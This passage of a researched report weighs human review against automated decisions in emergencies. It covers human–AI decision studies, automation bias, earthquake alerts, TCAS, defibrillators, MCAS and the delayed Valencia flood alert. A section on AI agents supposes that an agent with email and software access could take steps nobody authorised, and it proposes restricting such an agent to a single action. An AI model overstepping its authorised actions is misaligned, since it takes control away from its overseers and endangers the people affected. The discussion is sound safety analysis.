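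When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, while people who are worse than the machine are worse at spotting its mistakes.

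They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people classified hotel reviews and pictures of birds. The table adds the trauma and ambulance results. Each row shows accuracy on a different task, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
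| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Life-saving treatment, Mastrianni and colleagues | about 55% | 75%, set by the researchers | 64–68% |
| First ambulance, MADLAD | 62.5% | 72.2%, estimated | 68.3% |

A fire captain who judges house fires better than any available software might gain from software advice and should probably keep the final call. A dispatcher who ranks patients less accurately than the software would also gain from advice, but patients might do better still if the software made the final ranking.

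Newer AI hasn't clearly changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks, and just 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The published experiments also don't reflect the latest models. If AI improves faster than people learn to judge its advice, an unnecessary human check could do more harm.

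These experiments can't settle how useful a human check is in a rare disaster. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the experiments in the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session.

### Following the machine the wrong way

The clinicians and the Copenhagen dispatchers mostly erred by ignoring good advice. People can also follow bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. An experiment at Georgia Tech demonstrated this.

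Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide volunteers to a conference room. It navigated badly for half of them. While the volunteers were in the room, unaware the study was about emergencies, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing the way out. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

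In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which entered the wrong room and went round in circles in the bad demonstrations. During the simulated fire, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the door the volunteers had come in by, which had exit signs. In small follow-up tests, the researchers told some people that the robot had broken down, and for others it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some people still followed it, and most of those sent towards the dark room didn't leave by the safe way they had come in.

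The researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. But most of the volunteers were students taking part in a university study, and they may have trusted the university more than the robot. They were also trying to get out, and nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. Staging a convincing fire is difficult, so some researchers have turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that many influences on overtrust remain unexplored.

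People can also fail to intervene when it is their job to do so. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which nearly 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

Automation bias and alert fatigue may both come from experience with the machine. An officer who has seen 20 false flood alarms has reason to doubt the next one, while an officer whose system has been right for three years has little reason to check it. Neither habit helps much when the system behaves differently from usual. Raising the alert threshold would reduce alert fatigue, but it could worsen automation bias because every remaining alert would seem more trustworthy.

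### Losing the skill to step in

A person who watches a machine all day may also become less able to replace it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She explained that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But physical skills decline without practice, and people find it harder to remember knowledge they rarely use. Automation therefore makes the operator less skilled, even though taking over requires more skill than usual.

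Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the situation. An operator who controls a process continuously has a picture in his head of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. The flood officer has five minutes after her phone wakes her. She may know the river well and still lack time to work out why the software predicts a flood that she doesn't expect.

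A person can't realistically watch a machine all the time. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Another alarm can detect faults, but then someone has to notice when that alarm fails. Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to tell which of a computer's decisions are wrong if the service installed it because it makes better decisions than people, and Bainbridge called this task impossible.

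Her paper argues from earlier research, mostly on industrial plants, and doesn't measure how quickly dispatchers would lose their skills. In a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considers her concerns still relevant. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*. They also cite research in which people monitoring an automated system noticed failures more slowly than people doing the work themselves, and warn that a paramedic could miss subtle changes in a patient if AI were watching the vital signs.

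The Copenhagen trial shows why lost skill would matter. The software processed only about 75% of calls, because its servers were too small and sometimes went down. Dispatchers could handle the rest without it because they were still making the decisions every day. If a service had let software decide for several years, an ordinary server failure could be much more dangerous.

### Which remedies have been tested?

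More time can help people correct a machine, but its effect may depend on whether they see the machine's answer before making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments on this. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction first, and they moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision first, and more time made them readier to accept the AI's advice. Under time pressure, people seem to stay close to whatever answer they started with.

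A service could therefore make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Experiments show that this kind of "cognitive forcing" makes people less likely to accept both good and bad AI advice. People also found such systems less useful. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues under time pressure, people answered faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the advice first. None of the participants in the three time-pressure experiments were experts in the tasks.

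Showing information without a recommendation may leave more room for judgement. In the trauma study, the summary alone raised the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 26%, but the confidence interval ran from a 21% reduction to a 98% increase. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no clear difference between the summary alone and the summary with recommendations. The summary may help, but the study was too small to show it.

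Showing people the machine's confidence has had disappointing results. In MADLAD, red markings meant high confidence and were right 78.5% of the time, while orange markings meant low confidence and were right 67.4% of the time. The dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis also found no overall benefit from confidence levels or explanations.

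Using confidence to decide who makes the choice looks more promising. After their trial, the Swedish researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had decided the high-confidence cases and the dispatchers the rest. About 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost as many as if the dispatchers had always followed the software. Dispatchers would still have made about half the decisions, which would have given them some practice. However, nobody in the trial worked this way.

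In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought the dispatchers should have had more training on the alerts, but they didn't test whether it would have changed the result. Using a system for longer may not be enough. In MADLAD, the dispatchers' choices without advice didn't improve over nearly four years, and there was no clear change in how often they followed the marking. The best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by 2% each month. This could have been chance, but if the fall continued throughout the trial, it would at least halve the odds.

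People may need feedback to improve on the machine. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, person and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. No experiment in the set had varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

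An ambulance service could provide such feedback by telling dispatchers afterwards which alerts they had been right to ignore. Copenhagen has already linked its calls to a national register to find out which patients had suffered a cardiac arrest. A mayor who orders one evacuation in a career can't learn this way and would have to gain experience through rehearsals. Bainbridge recommended simulators and short periods of manual control, and airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. She also warned that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general problem-solving as well as set responses.

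Another approach is to give the person and the machine different parts of the task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis did this in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, though again the studies weren't designed to prove the cause. The Swedish dispatchers already worked partly in this way. They first set aside the cases that should be decided on distance or because a patient was lying out in the cold, and used the software to compare only the others.

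## What happens where machines act without waiting for a person?

The dispatchers in the ambulance trials had time, if only 20 seconds, to consider the software's advice. Some emergencies allow less time or happen where nobody is qualified to judge, and in a few of these, people have already handed the decision to a machine. Earthquake alerts go out automatically. Airliners carry a system whose instructions pilots must follow over an air traffic controller's, and a public defibrillator decides whether a person's heart needs a shock. These machines have mostly worked well, but a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that also acted by itself led to two crashes.

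### From the first tremor to the alert

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already started and send a message that travels faster than the shaking. The first waves to arrive, called P-waves, travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage. The stronger S-waves follow at about 3.5 kilometres a second.

Suppose software takes 8 seconds to detect an earthquake and issue an alert, and phones take another 4 to receive it. In a town 70 kilometres away, the S-waves arrive about 20 seconds after the earthquake starts, so people get 8 seconds' warning. In a town 35 kilometres away, the waves arrive after 10 seconds, before the alert does. If an official took 10 seconds to approve the alert, it would reach the farther town too late as well.

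ShakeAlert, an earthquake early warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS) with universities and other partners, covers California, Oregon and Washington. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One program estimates the location and magnitude from the first few seconds of P-waves. Another uses the strength of the shaking to trace how far the fault has broken, and a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. The system combines their estimates, predicts the shaking in each area and, without waiting for a person, issues a message if the magnitude and shaking exceed set thresholds.

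Licensed partners then pass the message to phones or use it to trigger equipment. The MyShake app alerts people to earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more if the predicted shaking in their area is at least 3 on the Modified Mercalli scale, which measures shaking at a particular place. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts require at least magnitude 5 and shaking of 4. USGS set these minimums with the states' emergency agencies, so officials decided when alerts should go out long before the earthquake.

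These levels are well below 6, where shaking starts to cause damage. Large earthquakes take time to grow, so waiting for a prediction of damaging shaking would use up much of the warning time. McGuire and colleagues found that warning times drop considerably if the alert waits for a predicted intensity of 5 instead of 4. ShakeAlert therefore alerts many people who will feel only gentle shaking in order to reach those in danger sooner. The latest version also pauses some alerts, as a compromise between speed near the epicentre and accuracy further away.

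### Stopping trains

Trains can respond to the same data automatically. On BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, a server signals trains to slow to 27 mph when the intensity exceeds 4. BART's *Earthquake Safety* says that slowing to that speed from 70 mph takes about 20 seconds. A distant earthquake might give 50 seconds' warning. One centred within BART's area gives none, but the trains still start slowing without waiting for a driver to react.

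The machine makes only the decision that can't wait, and people take over soon afterwards. BART holds most trains, though not those in the tunnel under the bay, for at least five minutes while control-centre staff check for damage. Operators then drive slowly and inspect the track as they go.

Metrolink's earthquake warning system in southern California stopped three trains during a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in April 2025, the first time it had brought trains to a full stop since its launch in 2023. Rodriguez (2025), in *Metrolink's Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential*, calls this a significant activation, but he manages train control systems at Metrolink and doesn't report that any of the trains would otherwise have derailed.

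In the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, a seismometer on Japan's Pacific coast measured shaking above a set level, and an automatic system cut the power along about 170 kilometres of the Tohoku high-speed line. According to the Government of Japan (2013), two trains in that section were travelling at about 270 km/h, and their emergency brakes came on about 10 seconds before the tremors arrived. A train can't stop from that speed in 10 seconds, but it can slow down before the track starts to move. One high-speed train derailed in the earthquake (Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013).

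The operator has since worked on an upgrade to cut the average time between detection and braking from 3.9 seconds to 1.3, Nordot reported. This would stop a train travelling at 320 km/h about 230 metres sooner.

### ShakeAlert's record

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that ShakeAlert registered 95 events of magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023, and that 94 of them were real earthquakes. That is a positive predictive value of about 99%, compared with 17.8% for the cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen. The system placed some of the earthquakes more than 100 kilometres from where they happened, and it produced no estimate for four others at the edges of its network.

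The Congressional Research Service report *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 41 public alerts in the same period, all for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. It adds that Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started. So the 99% figure shows that the system rarely reports earthquakes that didn't happen, but not how well it protects people from a destructive one.

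The evidence is mixed. Two large earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, a few months before public alerts went statewide. McGuire and colleagues report that in the first (magnitude 6.4), places with strong shaking had no significant warning. In the second (magnitude 7.1), 25% to 30% of places with an intensity of 6 could have had a usable warning. No place with an intensity of 7 or more could have had one, even if phones had received the alert instantly. Data links failed, but the warning system's design was also at fault, because it relied so heavily on the first few seconds of P-waves that its magnitude estimate could never have reached 7.1.

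USGS and its partners spent years rebuilding the system. In simulated earthquakes of at least magnitude 7, the new version could give usable warnings to many places where the shaking reached intensity 7 or 8. In December 2024, a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California. The system's first magnitude estimate came after 15 seconds and was only 5.6, but this was enough to pass the alert threshold. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports about five million phone alerts and maximum warnings of 5 to 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking. This performance was partly luck, because a spurious signal from one station kept the estimated location accurate.

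People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so the shortest of those warnings would have been barely enough. These figures measure the time people had, but nobody has used them to show how many people took cover or avoided an injury.

### The false alert of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, shortly after 8 a.m., phones as far away as San Francisco warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. There was no earthquake. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, quotes a project scientist who said that the system had not mistakenly sent a warning before. (The one event in the earlier count that wasn't an earthquake may not have led to a public alert.)

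USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The system treated bad readings from five stations as a single earthquake. Three of the readings came from malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres, one from a broken seismometer and one from local noise in a city. Software safeguards should have rejected them but didn't.

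Comparing several stations normally protects against one bad sensor. In this case, three of the five stations' readings had a common cause, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The same thing can happen with people, for instance when three callers report a fire they all read about in the same online post.

A human check would probably not have helped. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) shows that if the earthquake had been real, strong waves would have reached Carson City about seven seconds after the message. A seismologist would have had less time than that to recognise a communications fault. Scientists could only delete the earthquake from the website afterwards and disconnect some of the Nevada stations while they investigated.

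### Japan's harder test

The Japan Meteorological Agency has issued public earthquake warnings since 2007. It does so when it predicts shaking of at least "5 lower" on Japan's 0-to-7 scale, which splits levels 5 and 6 in two. Severe damage becomes likely at about 5 lower.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's annual record, *令和７年（2025 年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025), lists 13 warnings in 2025. Shaking reached 5 lower on Japan's seismic intensity scale in seven of these cases, fell one step short in five and two steps short in one. Eight more earthquakes reached that level without a warning. So the system warned of only 7 of the 15 earthquakes it should have, a sensitivity of about 47%.

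Seven of the eight misses were near the Tokara Islands, a remote chain south of Kyushu. Elsewhere, the system warned of five earthquakes out of six. In five of the misses, its final forecast was one step below the warning level. The Japanese record still looks much worse than ShakeAlert's 94 out of 95, mainly because the test is harder. ShakeAlert's score depends only on whether it was right that an earthquake was happening, whereas the Japanese figures compare predicted shaking with actual shaking.

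The speed of warnings also varies. When a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori in December 2025, the agency issued a warning 4.1 seconds after detecting it. The warning for an earthquake off Sanriku the following April took 19.8 seconds, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*.

Some errors have been much larger. Kodera, Hayashimoto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Developments of the Nationwide Earthquake Early Warning System in Japan* that in 2011 the system warned the region nearest the epicentre in time but underestimated the shaking around Tokyo, because it treated the earthquake as a single point when the fault was breaking over a huge area. In January 2018, it mistook two small earthquakes 400 kilometres apart for one larger one. In July 2020, it placed a remote earthquake 440 kilometres too far north, and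 the people it warned felt nothing.

Engineers changed the software after each of these failures. A method added in 2018 predicts shaking from what nearby instruments have already measured. It leaves less time to react, but it works even when the system has misjudged the earthquake. The agency uses the higher of its two predictions for each area, accepting more false alarms to avoid missed warnings.

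The repairs sometimes correct only part of an error. In June 2024, the system estimated a magnitude 6.0 earthquake on the Noto peninsula at 7.4 and warned a large part of the main island. Noguchi, in *2024 年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および 6 月 3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応*, an official account of that year's warnings, reports that the correction introduced in November would have reduced the estimate only to 7.0. But engineers could at least test the correction by running the recorded waves through the new software.

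### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen crash

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which signals the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and calculates how soon a collision could occur. If one might be roughly 15 to 35 seconds away, the system instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The system selects the maneuver, and on most aircraft the pilots fly it by hand.

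On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing and a Russian Tupolev carrying many schoolchildren were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

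The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had issued. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

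The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably also if both had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The collision therefore doesn't simply show that the machine was right and the controller was wrong. There are good reasons to prefer TCAS, which has fresher data than a controller's radar screen and coordinates both aircraft, but much of the benefit of the new rule comes from each crew knowing that the other will follow it.

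### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical activity through pads on the patient's chest. A shock helps with only a few abnormal rhythms, mainly ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. If the device detects one of these rhythms, it charges and prompts the rescuer to press a button. If it doesn't, pressing the button does nothing, even if the rescuer is sure the patient needs a shock. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves after a warning.

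Defibrillators with a shock button formally keep a human in the loop, but most bystanders can't read a heart rhythm, so they can't check the device's analysis. They can check that nobody is touching the patient, which the device can't detect. People also make the first decision, whether to use the device, because someone has to notice that the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally before attaching the pads.

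Manufacturers can test the software on libraries of heart recordings that specialists have classified. The American Heart Association's performance goals include recognising more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and advising a shock for fewer than 1% of normal rhythms.

There is also direct evidence that the devices save lives. In the Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, researchers randomly assigned places such as shopping centres and apartment buildings to have volunteers trained in resuscitation either with or without a defibrillator. In the places with defibrillators, 30 people survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 in the others, and the devices delivered no inappropriate shocks. The trial compared having a device with having none, so it can't show whether a cardiologist, who usually wouldn't be available in such places, would have judged the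 rhythms better.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and didn't compare their readings.

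In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times with switches on their controls, but each time it could start again five seconds after they let go. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power to the tail's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. All 157 people on board died.

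Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that a crew would recognise the symptoms as a familiar fault and respond within seconds. But the bad sensor also set off several other warnings. The pilots could override MCAS, but first they had to work out what was wrong, and they had little time to do so while the aircraft was diving.

American regulators kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

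### What the successful systems share

The table compares what each system can do and what happens when it is wrong.

| System | What triggers it | What it does | Likely cost of acting wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake alert | Predicted shaking above a set level | Sends a message | A fright and less trust in the next alert |
| Train braking | Shaking, measured or predicted | Slows or stops trains | A delay |
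| TCAS | An aircraft about to come too close | Orders a climb or descent | Usually a small change of altitude |
| Defibrillator | A heart rhythm that a shock can treat | Allows or gives a shock | Possible harm to the patient, but such errors are rare |
| Original MCAS | One sensor's reading | Pushes the nose down repeatedly | Loss of the aircraft |

In the successful cases, someone must act within seconds or minutes, and a person could die while waiting for an expert. (Officials often have hours to issue a flood or wildfire warning, so lack of time is a weaker reason to automate those.) Instruments can measure the trigger, and the machine has only one or two possible responses. Engineers have tested the systems on years of recordings and real events. The people affected know roughly what the machine will do, and a rule set beforehand determines whose instruction takes priority.

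MCAS met some of these conditions, with a measurable trigger, a single task and very little time, but a narrow system isn't automatically safe. It depended on one sensor, could repeat its action indefinitely and surprised the pilots who were supposed to correct it. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning* similarly cautions that an alert based on one seismograph may be false because of lightning or a broken device. But a false earthquake alert only makes people take cover unnecessarily. The harm of a needless action, C in the flood-siren formula, is small for most of these systems and was enormous for MCAS. A system that can do that much harm should act only when it is almost certain, and a single sensor can't provide that certainty.

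### Why this doesn't carry over to AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email or other software. In an emergency operations centre, an agent might read incoming reports, reassign ambulances, close roads and tell hospitals to prepare for patients. It could do far more than an earthquake alert, including responding to situations nobody has written a rule for.

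That flexibility also makes the good record of narrow systems poor evidence about agents. A defibrillator can only give a shock or withhold it, and engineers can test that choice on thousands of recordings. Nobody can list every sequence of messages and orders that an agent might produce, and there is no library of a thousand hospital evacuations with the right decision marked on each. A pilot knows what a TCAS order means, but a nurse whose ambulance an agent has just sent elsewhere may not know whether that was a mistake or a response to something worse. An agent with access to email and other software could also take steps that nobody authorised.

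Research on automated emergency response hasn't filled these gaps. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, a preprint by Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), reviews 198 studies and finds that researchers have done too little to verify decision algorithms, which may also fail in conditions they weren't built for.

A capable agent could still have advantages over the older systems. It might have detected that the two sensors on a 737 MAX disagreed, or taken into account that a Nevada station had been sending bad data all week. To use these advantages while limiting the damage the agent could do, a town could let it choose when to act but allow it only one action, such as sounding the flood siren. The town would still need to test how well the agent chose the moment, because a siren's 30 years of reliable service would not show how well the agent times it.

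## What has it cost when officials decided late or wrongly?

Human decision-makers have also failed in emergencies. In eastern Spain in October 2024, officials debated a phone alert for about three hours, although sending it took less than three minutes. By the time they sent it, most of the flood's victims were probably already dead. Inquiries into other floods and fires describe similar delays, but hasty evacuations have also killed people.

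### Valencia, 29 October 2024

The worst of the flood came down the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs through the suburbs south of Valencia. In Spain, the weather agency forecasts the rain, a river basin authority measures the water, and the regional government decides whether to warn the public. Its strongest tool is ES-Alert, which sets off an alarm on every phone in a chosen area.

The table combines two documents from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO, with the investigating judge's account. The ministry documents are a chronology (MITECO, 2024) and a press note, *Datos disponibles proporcionados por la Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar durante la DANA* (2024). *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (Ferrer, 2026) summarises the judge's account. The weather agency and the basin authority belong to the ministry, so it has an interest in showing that they did their jobs. Salomé Pradas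 was the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Jorge Suárez was her deputy director of emergencies.

| Time | Water and forecasts | Officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7:36 | Red rain warning for the southern coast, extended at 9:43 | |
| 12:07 | Email reports 264 cubic metres a second in the Poyo | Emergency centre warns people to keep away from rivers and ravines |
| 16:13 | Email reports that the flow has fallen to 28.7 | |
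| 17:00 | Flow starts rising sharply | Emergency committee meets |
| 17:30 | Flow is back at the level that prompted the midday warning | No new warning |
| 17:45 | | Suárez reads out a draft alert telling people to go to high places at once |
| 18:00 | | Pradas suspends the meeting to consider the options |
| 18:38 | | A technician emails a draft telling people to stay at home |
| 18:43 | Email reports 1,686 cubic metres a second | |
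| 18:55 | Flow reaches 2,282 and sweeps the gauge away | |
| 19:08 | | "Stay at home" becomes "avoid travel" |
| 20:11 | | The alert goes out |

The delay had several causes. The committee was worried about the Forata dam, on another river, and first planned to warn only the towns below it. Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered* reports that officials had to widen the area once they learned about the Poyo. Pradas doubted that she could legally tell people to stay at home, although Suárez assured her that she could. The judge couldn't establish whom she consulted. Officials also corrected the Valencian spelling in the draft.

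Pradas appears to have held the final call. A technician testified that Pradas had ordered that nothing go out until she authorised it, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. The judge found that the region didn't need the national government's approval, according to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026). Pradas has said that the text was entirely a matter for the technicians. Ara reported in December 2025 that she denied her requests had delayed it.

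### Did the officials know?

The regional government blames the basin authority, which sent no warning about the flow in the Poyo between 16:13 and 18:43. The flow had passed 150 cubic metres a second by about 17:00, according to the government's statement in TodoAlicante (2024). El Español reports in *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026) that the authority's president has acknowledged not telling the committee about the rise. Fire crews had been watching the ravine, but their commanders withdrew them before 15:00.

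The authority did send other warnings. Its rain gauges trigger a message when more than 30 mm falls in an hour or 50 mm in four hours, and MITECO lists nine of these messages for the Poyo and the nearby town of Chiva between 16:26 and 19:28. The trigger was automatic, but it only led to an email. Suárez testified that the flow figures arrived without any interpretation, among hundreds of emails, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El subdirector de Emergencias estimó entre 200 y 300 muertos*. The emergency phone line was also overwhelmed. It received 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00, and Ara reports that the line's staff didn't tell their superiors that the ravine had overflowed.

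The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, rejects the claim that the committee lacked information. A military officer testified that videos of the flooded ravine were circulating in the room by 19:00, Levante-EMV reports in *La jueza de la dana constata que el Cecopi conoció las inundaciones* (2026). Missing or unread data may explain much of the delay before 19:00, but it can't easily explain the next 71 minutes.

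### The deaths and the court case

The judge believes most of the victims had died by 20:11, according to laSexta's *El 112 del País Vasco recibió más de 30 avisos*, but nobody has published an exact count. Safe Communities Portugal, drawing on Spanish press accounts of the investigation, reports that most of the victims disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00. Some people further inland had died before the committee met, so no alert it sent could have saved them.

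The alert's wording mattered as well as its timing. Ara's *The water was up to his neck when they sent the alert* cites a count of 103 bodies found by rescuers on ground floors and 35 in car parks and basements. Someone who obeyed the 20:11 message and avoided travel could still have drowned at home. The judge thinks the first draft, which told people to go up, would have been fully effective. Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* that in November 2026 she described confinement as the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. Sending the 18:38 draft immediately would therefore have reached people earlier but given some of them dangerous advice.

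By late October 2026, the court had counted 233 deaths in the province and was examining six more, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026). The court is investigating Pradas and her former second-in-command, Emilio Argüeso, for negligent homicide and injury. The investigation runs until at least 30 April 2027, and neither has been convicted. In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were "clear signs" that the two could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of the city, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026).

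A higher court was less sure, and in March 2026 it refused to open a case against Carlos Mazón, who was regional president at the time of the flood and spent much of that afternoon at lunch with a journalist. El Español reports that the court found no proof that his conduct caused the deaths and also questioned whether the late, badly worded alert had caused them. It can be very likely that an earlier alert would have saved many people even if nobody can prove that a particular person would have received it, believed it and reached the stairs.

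### Would a gauge have done better?

A trigger set at 150 cubic metres a second would have sent an alert at about 17:00, and one set at the midday level would have sent it at about 17:30, both more than two and a half hours before the actual alert. The gauge was still working then. Water began entering streets and houses in several places at around 18:30, so people would have had an hour or more to go upstairs, though we can't know how many would have gone.

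The same trigger would also have gone off around midday, when the flow reached 264 and then fell. People in the suburbs would have received an alarm, seen no disaster and received another five hours later. A good threshold is also easy to pick after the flood. To judge this one fairly, engineers would have to check how often the Poyo had passed 150 in earlier years without flooding anyone.

A system with a human on the loop might have suited this committee better than it suits an earthquake alert, because the committee had time to object. If the alert had been set to go out automatically ten minutes after the gauge passed its threshold, indecision would have led to a warning instead of silence. But the judge found that neither Pradas nor the fire chief adopted Suárez's first draft, and they might have blocked an automatic alert too.

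### Four other late warnings

In July 2021, a flood killed about 135 people in Germany's Ahr valley. The German broadcaster DW compared the criticism of officials there with that in Valencia. During the afternoon, the state environment agency forecast that the river at Altenahr would rise above five metres, past the record of 3.71. In the early evening it briefly cut the forecast to about four metres, then raised it again. The gauge failed at about 20:45. The district did not order an evacuation along the river until shortly after 23:00. In the early hours, 12 residents of a home for disabled people drowned in Sinzig, near the mouth of the river. The district administrator had delegated command. Prosecutors dropped the case against him in 2024 because they couldn't prove that faster action would have saved the victims.

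A wildfire burned Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, on 8 August 2023 and killed 102 people. Maui's emergency agency never sounded the outdoor sirens. Its head, who was at a conference on another island, later defended this decision by saying that people associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have fled uphill into the fire. The county sent an evacuation message to phones, but the fire and wind had cut power and phone service in much of the town.

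In Altadena, California, the Eaton fire started shortly after 18:00 on 7 January 2025. Officials ordered eastern neighbourhoods to evacuate that evening but didn't order western ones to leave until about 3:25 the next morning. All but one of the 19 people who died were in the west. In its review, the McChrystal Group, a consultancy hired by Los Angeles County, blamed outdated procedures and unclear responsibilities among the fire department, the sheriff and the emergency office. High winds had also grounded the aircraft that would normally have shown commanders where the fire was.

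On 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded before dawn and killed at least 117 people in Kerr County, Texas. The National Weather Service had sent a flash flood warning to phones in the area at 1:14 a.m. The county's emergency coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep until about 5:30. At 4:22, a firefighter asked the dispatcher to send the county's own alert, but she said she needed a supervisor's approval. Some residents heard nothing from the county for at least another hour.

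The last column is counterfactual. It gives a judgement about what would probably have happened if a rule had sent the alert.

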